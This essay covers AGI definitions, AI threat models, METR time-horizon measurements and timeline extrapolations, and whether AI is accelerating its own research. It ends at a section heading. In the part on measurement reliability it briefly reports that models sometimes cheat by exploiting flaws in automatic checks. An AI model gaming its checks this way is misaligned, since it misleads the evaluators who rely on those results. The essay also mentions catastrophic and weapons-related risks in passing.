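# When AGI-level AI might arrive, and which threats depend on it

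## What do "LLM-level" and "AGI-level" mean, and why does the difference matter for threats?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at the great majority of mental tasks. Several companies have set out to build it. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and when it might arrive. Both disagreements matter for safety because some of the harms people fear from AI would require AGI, while others require little more than the AI software already on sale.

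Most of that software runs on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that predict text. Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of writing by having it repeatedly guess the next fragment of a passage and adjusting it after each guess. They then train it further to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers they can check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, and they now handle images as well as text. When developers connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, and let it pursue a task over many steps, it is called an agent. An agent can book a flight for a user, for example, as well as explain how to do it.

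### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and how. It has five parts: an actor, a capability, access, an intent, and the defences in the way. When the actor is an AI system, a misaligned aim (one its developers did not want it to have) takes the place of intent.

Voice-cloning fraud shows how the parts fit together. A small gang rings an elderly woman in her grandson's voice, saying he has had an accident and needs money within the hour. The gang is the actor. Its capability is software that can imitate a particular voice, and someone to do the talking. For access it needs that software, a recording of the grandson, the woman's phone number and a bank account that can receive the money. The intent is theft. The defences are her habit of ringing back on a number she knows, the bank's delay on unusual transfers, and the police. Even with a perfect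 imitation, the gang gets nothing if it lacks the recording or the bank account, or if the woman rings her grandson back.

This fraud is already common. *The Dangers of LLMs* (2026), the first in a series of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites estimates of more than a billion dollars in damage from such scams, but gives no period or country. Most of the scammers still follow old scripts and fake only the voice. A language model could also take over the conversation, making small talk, answering objections and adjusting its tone to the victim's mood. That improvement in capability would also change the actor, because a gang that now needs one persuasive talker per call could run hundreds of calls at once. The bank account and the bank's delay would not change.

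### Machine guns and atom bombs

The July 2026 LessWrong series sorts AI threats by analogy with weapons and compares language models to machine guns. Fielding machine guns takes money and industry, so governments and large organisations get them first and benefit most. Small violent groups get them later and gain destructive power but little defence, since a few machine guns are enough to attack a building but are no use against a tank. On this view, language models mostly strengthen those who are already strong. A state that collects its citizens' messages, for example, gains far more from being able to read them cheaply than any citizen does. *The Dangers of LLMs* presents these threats as a minimum, the problems to expect even if AI turns out to be a "normal technology".

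The series' author compares language models to machine guns and AGI to the atom bomb. Machine guns fit into how people already thought about power, while the bomb forced governments to think about power differently, and the author expects AGI to do the same. The author does not claim to define general intelligence rigorously. The distinction is between the outlook of people who have taken in what language models can do and that of people who have taken in what AGI would mean.

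This is a shrewd description of how people think about AI, but it works less well for sorting threats, because it goes by the effect on the balance of power. The author puts help with chemical and biological weapons on the machine-gun side, reasoning that it adds nothing to the arsenal of a country with nuclear missiles, but also warns that terrorists with such help could inflict huge casualties. The bomb is also a misleading picture of how AI develops, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, whereas AI systems have so far gained their abilities gradually and unevenly. To be useful for judging threats, a definition has to specify what the system can do.

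### Four definitions

"LLM-level" means the capabilities of present language-model systems and their near extensions, which strengthen existing actors while people still take or steer the decisive steps. "AGI-level" means capabilities sufficient to replace human experts in most non-physical work, including long projects. Both terms describe ability rather than design, so a language model could reach AGI-level.

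That second wording is close to the definition in METR's *AGI*, a briefing paper from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper traces the idea to a 1997 text on international security, which described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. METR settles on AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months.

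The months-long duration is the most demanding part of METR's wording. Plenty of software can answer an expert's question, but sustaining a research project for months, and noticing mistakes made weeks earlier, is much harder. The wording doesn't specify the price or how many copies of the system anyone could run. It also leaves unclear whether "automates" refers to what a system could do or what employers have actually let it do, and years may separate the two.

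The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a stricter definition. The institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts who forecast the course of AI, and it needed a definition precise enough for them to forecast a date. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

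These conditions make sense for an economist, but they would exclude some dangerous systems. A model that a company keeps for its own use, or that an army holds in secret, would not count because it is not commercially available. Nor would a system that cost fifty times the human wage, though a government might pay that much to cripple a rival's power grid. A system that surpassed all professionals except patent lawyers would also fail, because the definition says "every". And the panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which may not be the year it arrives.

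The AI Futures Project, whose much-discussed scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid AI progress, has mostly dropped the word AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines narrower milestones instead, two of which recur throughout the debate.

One is the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The formal definition is based on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A SAR must match a research staff in which everyone is as skilled at this as the company's best researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to replace all of the company's programmers, using another 5%.

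The definition compares a SAR with people who have no AI. People working with AI might still do better than AI alone, so a SAR need not make human researchers useless, although the AI Futures Project describes it as making them obsolete. The definition also covers only AI research, so a SAR could be bad at other work, such as negotiation and biology.

The other, broader milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It would only have to manage any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power, so a TED-AI could exist while most office workers kept their jobs for lack of chips.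 The test excludes physical work and jobs that need somebody in the room. Where the AI Futures Project still uses "AGI", as in a table in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means TED-AI.

These definitions can't be simply ranked by difficulty. A secret system that outclassed every human expert would be a TED-AI but fail the LEAP test, because nobody could buy it, while a cheap product slightly better than the 90th percentile in every office job would pass the LEAP test without being a TED-AI. Two forecasters whose dates for "AGI" are decades apart may therefore disagree less than they seem to. The blogger Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people also count down to different events. Some mean the point when a system with certain abilities exists, others when it has some impact in the physical world, and others when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

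METR's wording is the most useful of the four for judging threats because it covers long projects and has no condition about price or sale that a determined attacker could ignore.

### Objections to the distinction

Many researchers doubt that there is a line to draw between the two levels, because AI abilities are so uneven. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that this horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's standard set of tasks. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, it looks two or three times shorter than on METR's set. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about two hundred hours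 on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the company work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real research work, partly because the people who build them favour tasks with a clear right answer.

*A Definition of AGI* proposes a quantified framework for comparing AI with human cognition. It argues that the lack of a concrete definition hides how far today's specialised systems are from human-level cognition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead treats machine intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AGI as one region of it.

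The objection is correct about current systems, but the distinction still holds. "AGI-level" describes a minimum standard across a system's abilities, which a system meets only when most of its weak fields have reached expert level. There is a wide range below that standard in which systems beat experts at some work and fail at other work, and current systems are somewhere in it. METR notes that the risks it lists for AGI could emerge to lesser degrees from earlier systems. But a difference in degree can still lead to a different kind of outcome. A disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, but spreads if each infects 1.1. Similarly, a project with ten indispensable steps may stall while AI can do only nine of them, then run by itself once AI can do the tenth.

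But a threat may not need all ten. Suppose that AI keeps roughly the profile of today's language models for years, superb in some fields and feeble in others. It could become powerful enough in one or two fields to cause a catastrophe and still be far below human level elsewhere, and anyone who was waiting for AGI before worrying would have waited too long. There is early evidence for at least the uneven profile. METR, citing OpenAI's September 2024 report on its model o1, records that evaluators rated the latest models' instructions for creating chemical and biological weapons above those of experts 72% of the time. o1 was nowhere near able to replace experts across most office work. (A written plan isn't a weapon, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work.)

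We should accept this objection. A threat's level refers to the abilities it requires, not the size of the harm, so "LLM-level" cannot mean "mild".

The difference between LLM-level and AGI-level systems affects how much their owners depend on other people. Powerful people have always needed large numbers of capable people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An owner of AGI-level systems would need them much less. Some critics also complain that talk of AGI turns attention away from the people who own and direct these systems, and they point out that a nuclear bomb destroys a city whatever anyone calls it. Those points are fair, but they leave out this change in the owners' position.

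In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI. He still gave roughly 20% to a group of scenarios in which they transform the world or wipe out humanity. In the route he describes, language models automate AI research within the existing approach, software progress becomes self-reinforcing, and the result is a model that could kill everyone but, he insists, would still not be an AGI.

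His reason concerns the internal structure of language models. A gigantic flowchart could list the action an intelligent being would take after every possible series of observations. It would behave intelligently without having the internal structure of a general intelligence, and a smaller flowchart would be a worse imitation. Ruthenis sees language models similarly, and he expects the supply of computing power to run out before the imitation becomes good enough to be lethal. He based part of this on his own work with o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

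Much of the dispute disappears if "AGI-level" refers to ability, because any system that does the work of experts is then at AGI-level, even a flowchart. Ruthenis grants that policy should be largely the same either way. The SAR is still hard to classify, because it may be expert only at building better AI. Zvi expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI. A reader commented under the LessWrong essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* that people worry about language models in particular because these might soon invent a better and more dangerous kind of AI, though presumably they would have to surpass human researchers first.

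If that is right, a system below AGI-level could bring AGI-level systems within months. But this forecast could be wrong. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, the outcomes after a SAR ranged from superintelligence within months to progress stalling until more computing power arrives. It therefore makes sense to treat the SAR as a separate milestone. A SAR alone would not enable the threats that need broad expert ability, but its arrival could leave very little time to prepare for them.

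### A working test

This suggests asking of any threat whether it still needs many capable people to cooperate or whether AI can do their part. LLM-level systems are enough to make a threat worse if the plan needs only a few people and some extra help, or if it needs many people and AI merely makes each of them more productive. If the plan has so far been impossible because too many skilled people would have to go along with it, and AI could replace them, the threat depends on AGI-level systems.

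The test works best when applied to each step of a threat separately. For example, a government that wants to watch its whole population may already have the intercepted messages, but in the past it needed a large staff to read them. A language model can now do much of that reading. People must still decide what counts as disloyalty, keep the system running when dissidents change their habits, and make the arrests. This is still an LLM-level threat because the model can replace the readers but not the police, though the government now has one fewer group of people who might refuse to take part.

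## How far have language models come since 2021, and where do the trends point?

In 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. It wrote fluent paragraphs but was very poor at mathematics. That year Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, and the best model they tried solved about 7% of them. OpenAI also introduced Codex, a related model with extra training on computer code. Given one attempt at each of 164 short programming exercises, Codex solved 29% and GPT-3 solved none. METR later estimated that GPT-3 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nine seconds.

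Scores then rose so fast that most of the tests became too easy to measure further progress, and all the scores given here are now out of date. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, as TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* recounts, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 was outscoring human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real faults in open-source software, the top score went from 4.4% to about 72% within a year. FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, remained difficult for longer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best models still improved from about 10% to about 25% on it during 2025.

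### The same abilities in late 2026

In mathematics, the best models have moved from exams to research. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge have achieved something much bigger by proving the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The check leaves little room for errors in the reasoning, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi called the proof "claimed" in an earlier post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and it is safer to keep calling it that until specialists have had time to examine it.

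According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

In programming, language models have gone from writing short functions to building whole applications. Zvi reports that Eli Tyre built software with Claude over two months, using 70 hours of screen time. When Tyre asked, Claude estimated that the work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours. A model's estimate of its own usefulness is weak evidence, but even a tenth of that figure would mean a tenfold speedup. Models can also handle much longer tasks. In late 2023, Rodriguez recalls, Claude could not view a photo or search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat application.

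The weaknesses are harder to list because they follow no clear pattern. For example, Zvi still finds the models remarkably bad at writing prose, and they are poor at deciding which research is worth doing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, which puts GPT-3 and the newest Claude on one scale. Percentage scores from different tests can't be combined into a single trend line from 2021 to 2026, because models go from failing each test to solving it within a few years.

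METR times skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. If nobody succeeds at a task, METR estimates its length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length, using a logarithmic scale on which each doubling in length is an equal step. The curve falls because models succeed less often at longer tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, and is always shorter.

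In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. On METR's older suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points put b at about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance at an eight-hour task, so it can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about thirty seconds long, though the curve is too rough to trust that far out.

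A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, so Claude's 30 hours on the chat application don't amount to a 30-hour horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks in the suite that take people 12 hours.

### From nine seconds to at least sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded versions of METR's estimates for most of the models below. The five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who now works at METR.

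| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than in the worked example because METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. The oldest models in the table have values only from the first suite.

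The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. It grew eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. Cotra puts the average for 2019 to 2025 at slightly under two doublings a year. People usually extrapolate either a doubling every seven months, based on the long record, or one every four months, based on the recent record.

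By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks before its release in September 2026, looking for signs that the model would greatly speed up AI research. One task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, the model had to rate conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten working days and took no payment, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

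The general overhaul followed on 20 November, when METR published its evaluations of publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more tasks with no single right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The exponential growth has continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but the models are weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment.

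In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is the work METR itself does. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are relevant to the SAR milestone, which depends on research taste. A model that can write any program researchers ask for is still far from that milestone if it can't think of experiments worth running.

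However, Newsroom America also reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. METR presumably set the bar below the level at which a model would be useful to it. Two verbal grades are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI hype, welcomed the more creative tests and was unsurprised by the results.

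The usual explanation for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. It works well when a program can check thousands of attempts, as it can with proofs and code. Nobody can check choices of research direction this way, because the results may take a year and people may still disagree about them. If this explanation is right, the most impressive trends in AI come from the kinds of work that are easiest to train models to do, and we should hesitate to assume they hold for other kinds of work.

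### The capability index

The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers a broader range of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives each model the single score that best fits its results across the benchmarks. Examiners use the same mathematics to compare candidates who took different exams. The unit is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167.

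Epoch puts the growth of the best score on its index at 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb for converting points into task lengths, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points.

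That agrees with METR's recent figure of four months, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own horizons. A single score also hides the differences between skills that matter most for threats. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September and led on mathematics, as Epoch AI noted, but not on software engineering.

### When would the horizon reach a working month?

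A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, is a safer starting point than Claude Mythos Preview, whose estimate is only a lower bound. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. That would happen in May 2027 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. A three-month project needs another 1.6 doublings, which adds about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one.

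The starting value in this calculation is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 66 hours at the fast rate, the best models would have reached a time horizon of one working month in July 2026. Starting from 5.3 hours at the slow rate, they would reach it around the beginning of 2029.

A later estimate is consistent with the first few months of the extrapolation. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Nine months of growth from 12 hours would give 57 hours at the fast rate and 29 at the slow one, so Todd's estimate falls between them, somewhat nearer the slow one. However, Todd converted index scores into task lengths rather than measuring task lengths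 directly.

The date also depends on the success rate required. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours. Projecting from there, the best models would reach a working month around the beginning of 2028 at the fast rate and in the spring of 2029 at the slow rate. Few employers would accept an 80% success rate on month-long projects, but it might be enough for an attacker who can try again.

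### How far to trust the measurements

Time horizons are hard to measure for strong models because the older suite has few long tasks, and Cotra notes that the lengths of these tasks are more often guessed than timed. A strong model solves nearly all the other tasks, so its measured horizon depends on a handful of results. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in an automatic check. With so few long tasks, counting these runs as successes rather than failures can change the horizon by a large factor.

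The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. Someone who gives up on a task leaves no completion time, so averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and has asked METR for the data.

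A factor of 2.3 sounds alarming, but on this scale it is only 1.2 doublings, or between five and eight months.

METR's curve assumes that equal steps on its time-horizon scale are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the shortest tasks in that range can soon do nearly all of them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

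Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easy part of the scale, so it was less of an achievement than it appeared. Growth since o1 has been faster, and it has come on the harder part. Fithian's correction therefore weakens the long-run seven-month doubling trend more than the recent four-month one, which makes it a weak argument for slow progress.

### Benchmarks and real work

These corrections don't address the objection that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Lee points out that office tasks depend on one another, their goals may change partway through, and people can disagree about whether they were done well.

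Some evidence has come from inside AI companies since September 2026. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives rates for broader groups of tasks, with agents completing 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Work that an agent reports as finished may also contain errors that take people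 considerable time to fix.

Naam builds his case on these data and a similar chart from Google. He finds that, at 80% success, AI can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times longer, and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than a hundred. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trends predict, so the gap is widening.

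Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take people who do such work every day. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. That's true, but if the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, not far from the factor of two or three that Redwood Research estimated for work inside AI companies.

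If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or five doublings, it would delay every date by 20 months at the fast rate and about three years at the slow one, but it would hardly refute the trend. Naam's stronger claim is that real work improves more slowly, and OpenAI's figures support this less clearly than he suggests. If we fit a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, which means OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

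If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubles every five months, it would reach a working month in the spring of 2029. The 80% horizon is growing much more slowly and would take until the 2040s. These projections are rough because each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the gap between them may help explain why people disagree so sharply about the same company's figures.

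OpenAI's data may have a bias that counts against Naam's argument. The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. People who trust an agent give it harder and vaguer work, so its success rate understates how much it has improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large this effect is. So far, people have cited Naam's chart in arguments more than they have analyzed it. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, for example, cites it in answer to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons and the ECI.

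Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can reliably do at work today, but he has not shown that their growth is an illusion. In seven months, agents at OpenAI more than doubled their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and these were messy work tasks that had not been simplified for a benchmark.

### From the trend to AGI-level ability

If the trend holds, a model will complete about half of the well-specified, checkable software tasks that take a person a month, probably between 2027 and 2029. That model would be very capable but might not be AGI-level, because the horizon covers only software tasks that someone else has defined, at a 50% success rate. No comparable record exists for management, law or diplomacy, and the only results on judgment are METR's first few.

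The evidence doesn't support a confident "no" either. None of these measures shows signs of a plateau, and the models' one recorded weakness in research design has shrunk within a year. Growth could also speed up if AI is already helping to build its successors. METR concluded in November that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, mostly because of such help. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

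Any estimate of when AGI-level systems will arrive therefore depends on assumptions that the trends can't provide, especially about how soon judgment and reliability will follow the skills that are easy to check. The trends are a better guide to particular abilities. For example, a model can practise breaking into computer networks much as it practises programming, because it's easy to check whether an attempt worked. We should expect models to become good at this well before they can run a company.

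## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

The dates worked out so far assume that AI improves at a steady rate. If AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones, the rate will rise and those dates will be too late. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and most forecasts that AGI will arrive very soon depend on it.

A one-time increase in pace would change the forecast most on the slow trend. If time horizons double every seven months, the best models will reach a time horizon of one working month in spring 2028. If the pace doubled in November 2026 and then stayed constant, that date would move to August 2027. The same change on the fast trend would bring the date forward by only about three months, and that trend may already include some of AI's help because it is based on recent data.

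AGI-level AI would arrive much sooner if the pace of progress kept rising than if it rose only once. Suppose it is four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles once, now, the wait is two years. If the pace also doubles again after each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, the four years' worth take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks, or just over eleven months in total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year if the acceleration compounds.

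### Where the loop can stall

AI research runs in a cycle. Somebody at an AI company thinks of a change to how a model works or learns, writes the code, tests it on a small scale using the company's chips, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Every so often, the company puts the changes that worked into a large training run, and the new model helps with the next round.

Anthropic said in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

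Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how an eightfold increase in code affects research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much code, because the other work would fill their days. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the new code is less useful than the old. Kwa assumes the new code is as good, line for line, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post raised the possibility that people now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

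Faster coding leads to more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth. These figures measure how much work people give to agents, including work that fails.

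AI has had less effect on how researchers choose what to try. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once, but the researchers say people still came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some working on the first stage, training on text, had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than an agent at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

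The remaining constraint is computing power. A company has a limited number of chips at any given time, so if its staff write experiments faster, the experiments may just wait longer to run. AI can ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but it can't yet do much to speed up the construction of data centres.

The loop can also weaken even if no single step is stuck, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Suppose each generation of models takes 50% more research than the one before. If each generation also makes research 30% faster, the next will take about 1.15 times as long to arrive (1.5/1.3). Progress then slows even though AI is helping more and more. If each generation instead doubles the speed of research, the next takes only three quarters as long. Generations would arrive after 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and mathematically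 an unlimited number would fit into four years. Some physical limit would intervene, but a great deal could happen before then.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Claims about how much AI speeds up research often confuse the productivity of a company's staff with the progress of the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the first precisely. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy with no AI but employees who did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving this.

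Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, with staff working for four weeks and waiting six for training runs. If AI makes the staff twice as productive, their work takes two weeks, the round takes eight, and progress is only 25% faster. Even infinitely fast staff would have to wait six weeks, which caps the gain at 67%. To double the pace, AI would have to shorten the runs as well, or help people learn more from each one.

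In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimates a twofold speedup in the company's overall progress. The 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right if about 45% of the research cycle gets no faster with AI.

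That doesn't make the poll reliable, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents are worth about as much as making the team 1.7 times as large. This estimate is far below 12, though it still rests on opinion and concerns different models at a different company.

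### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

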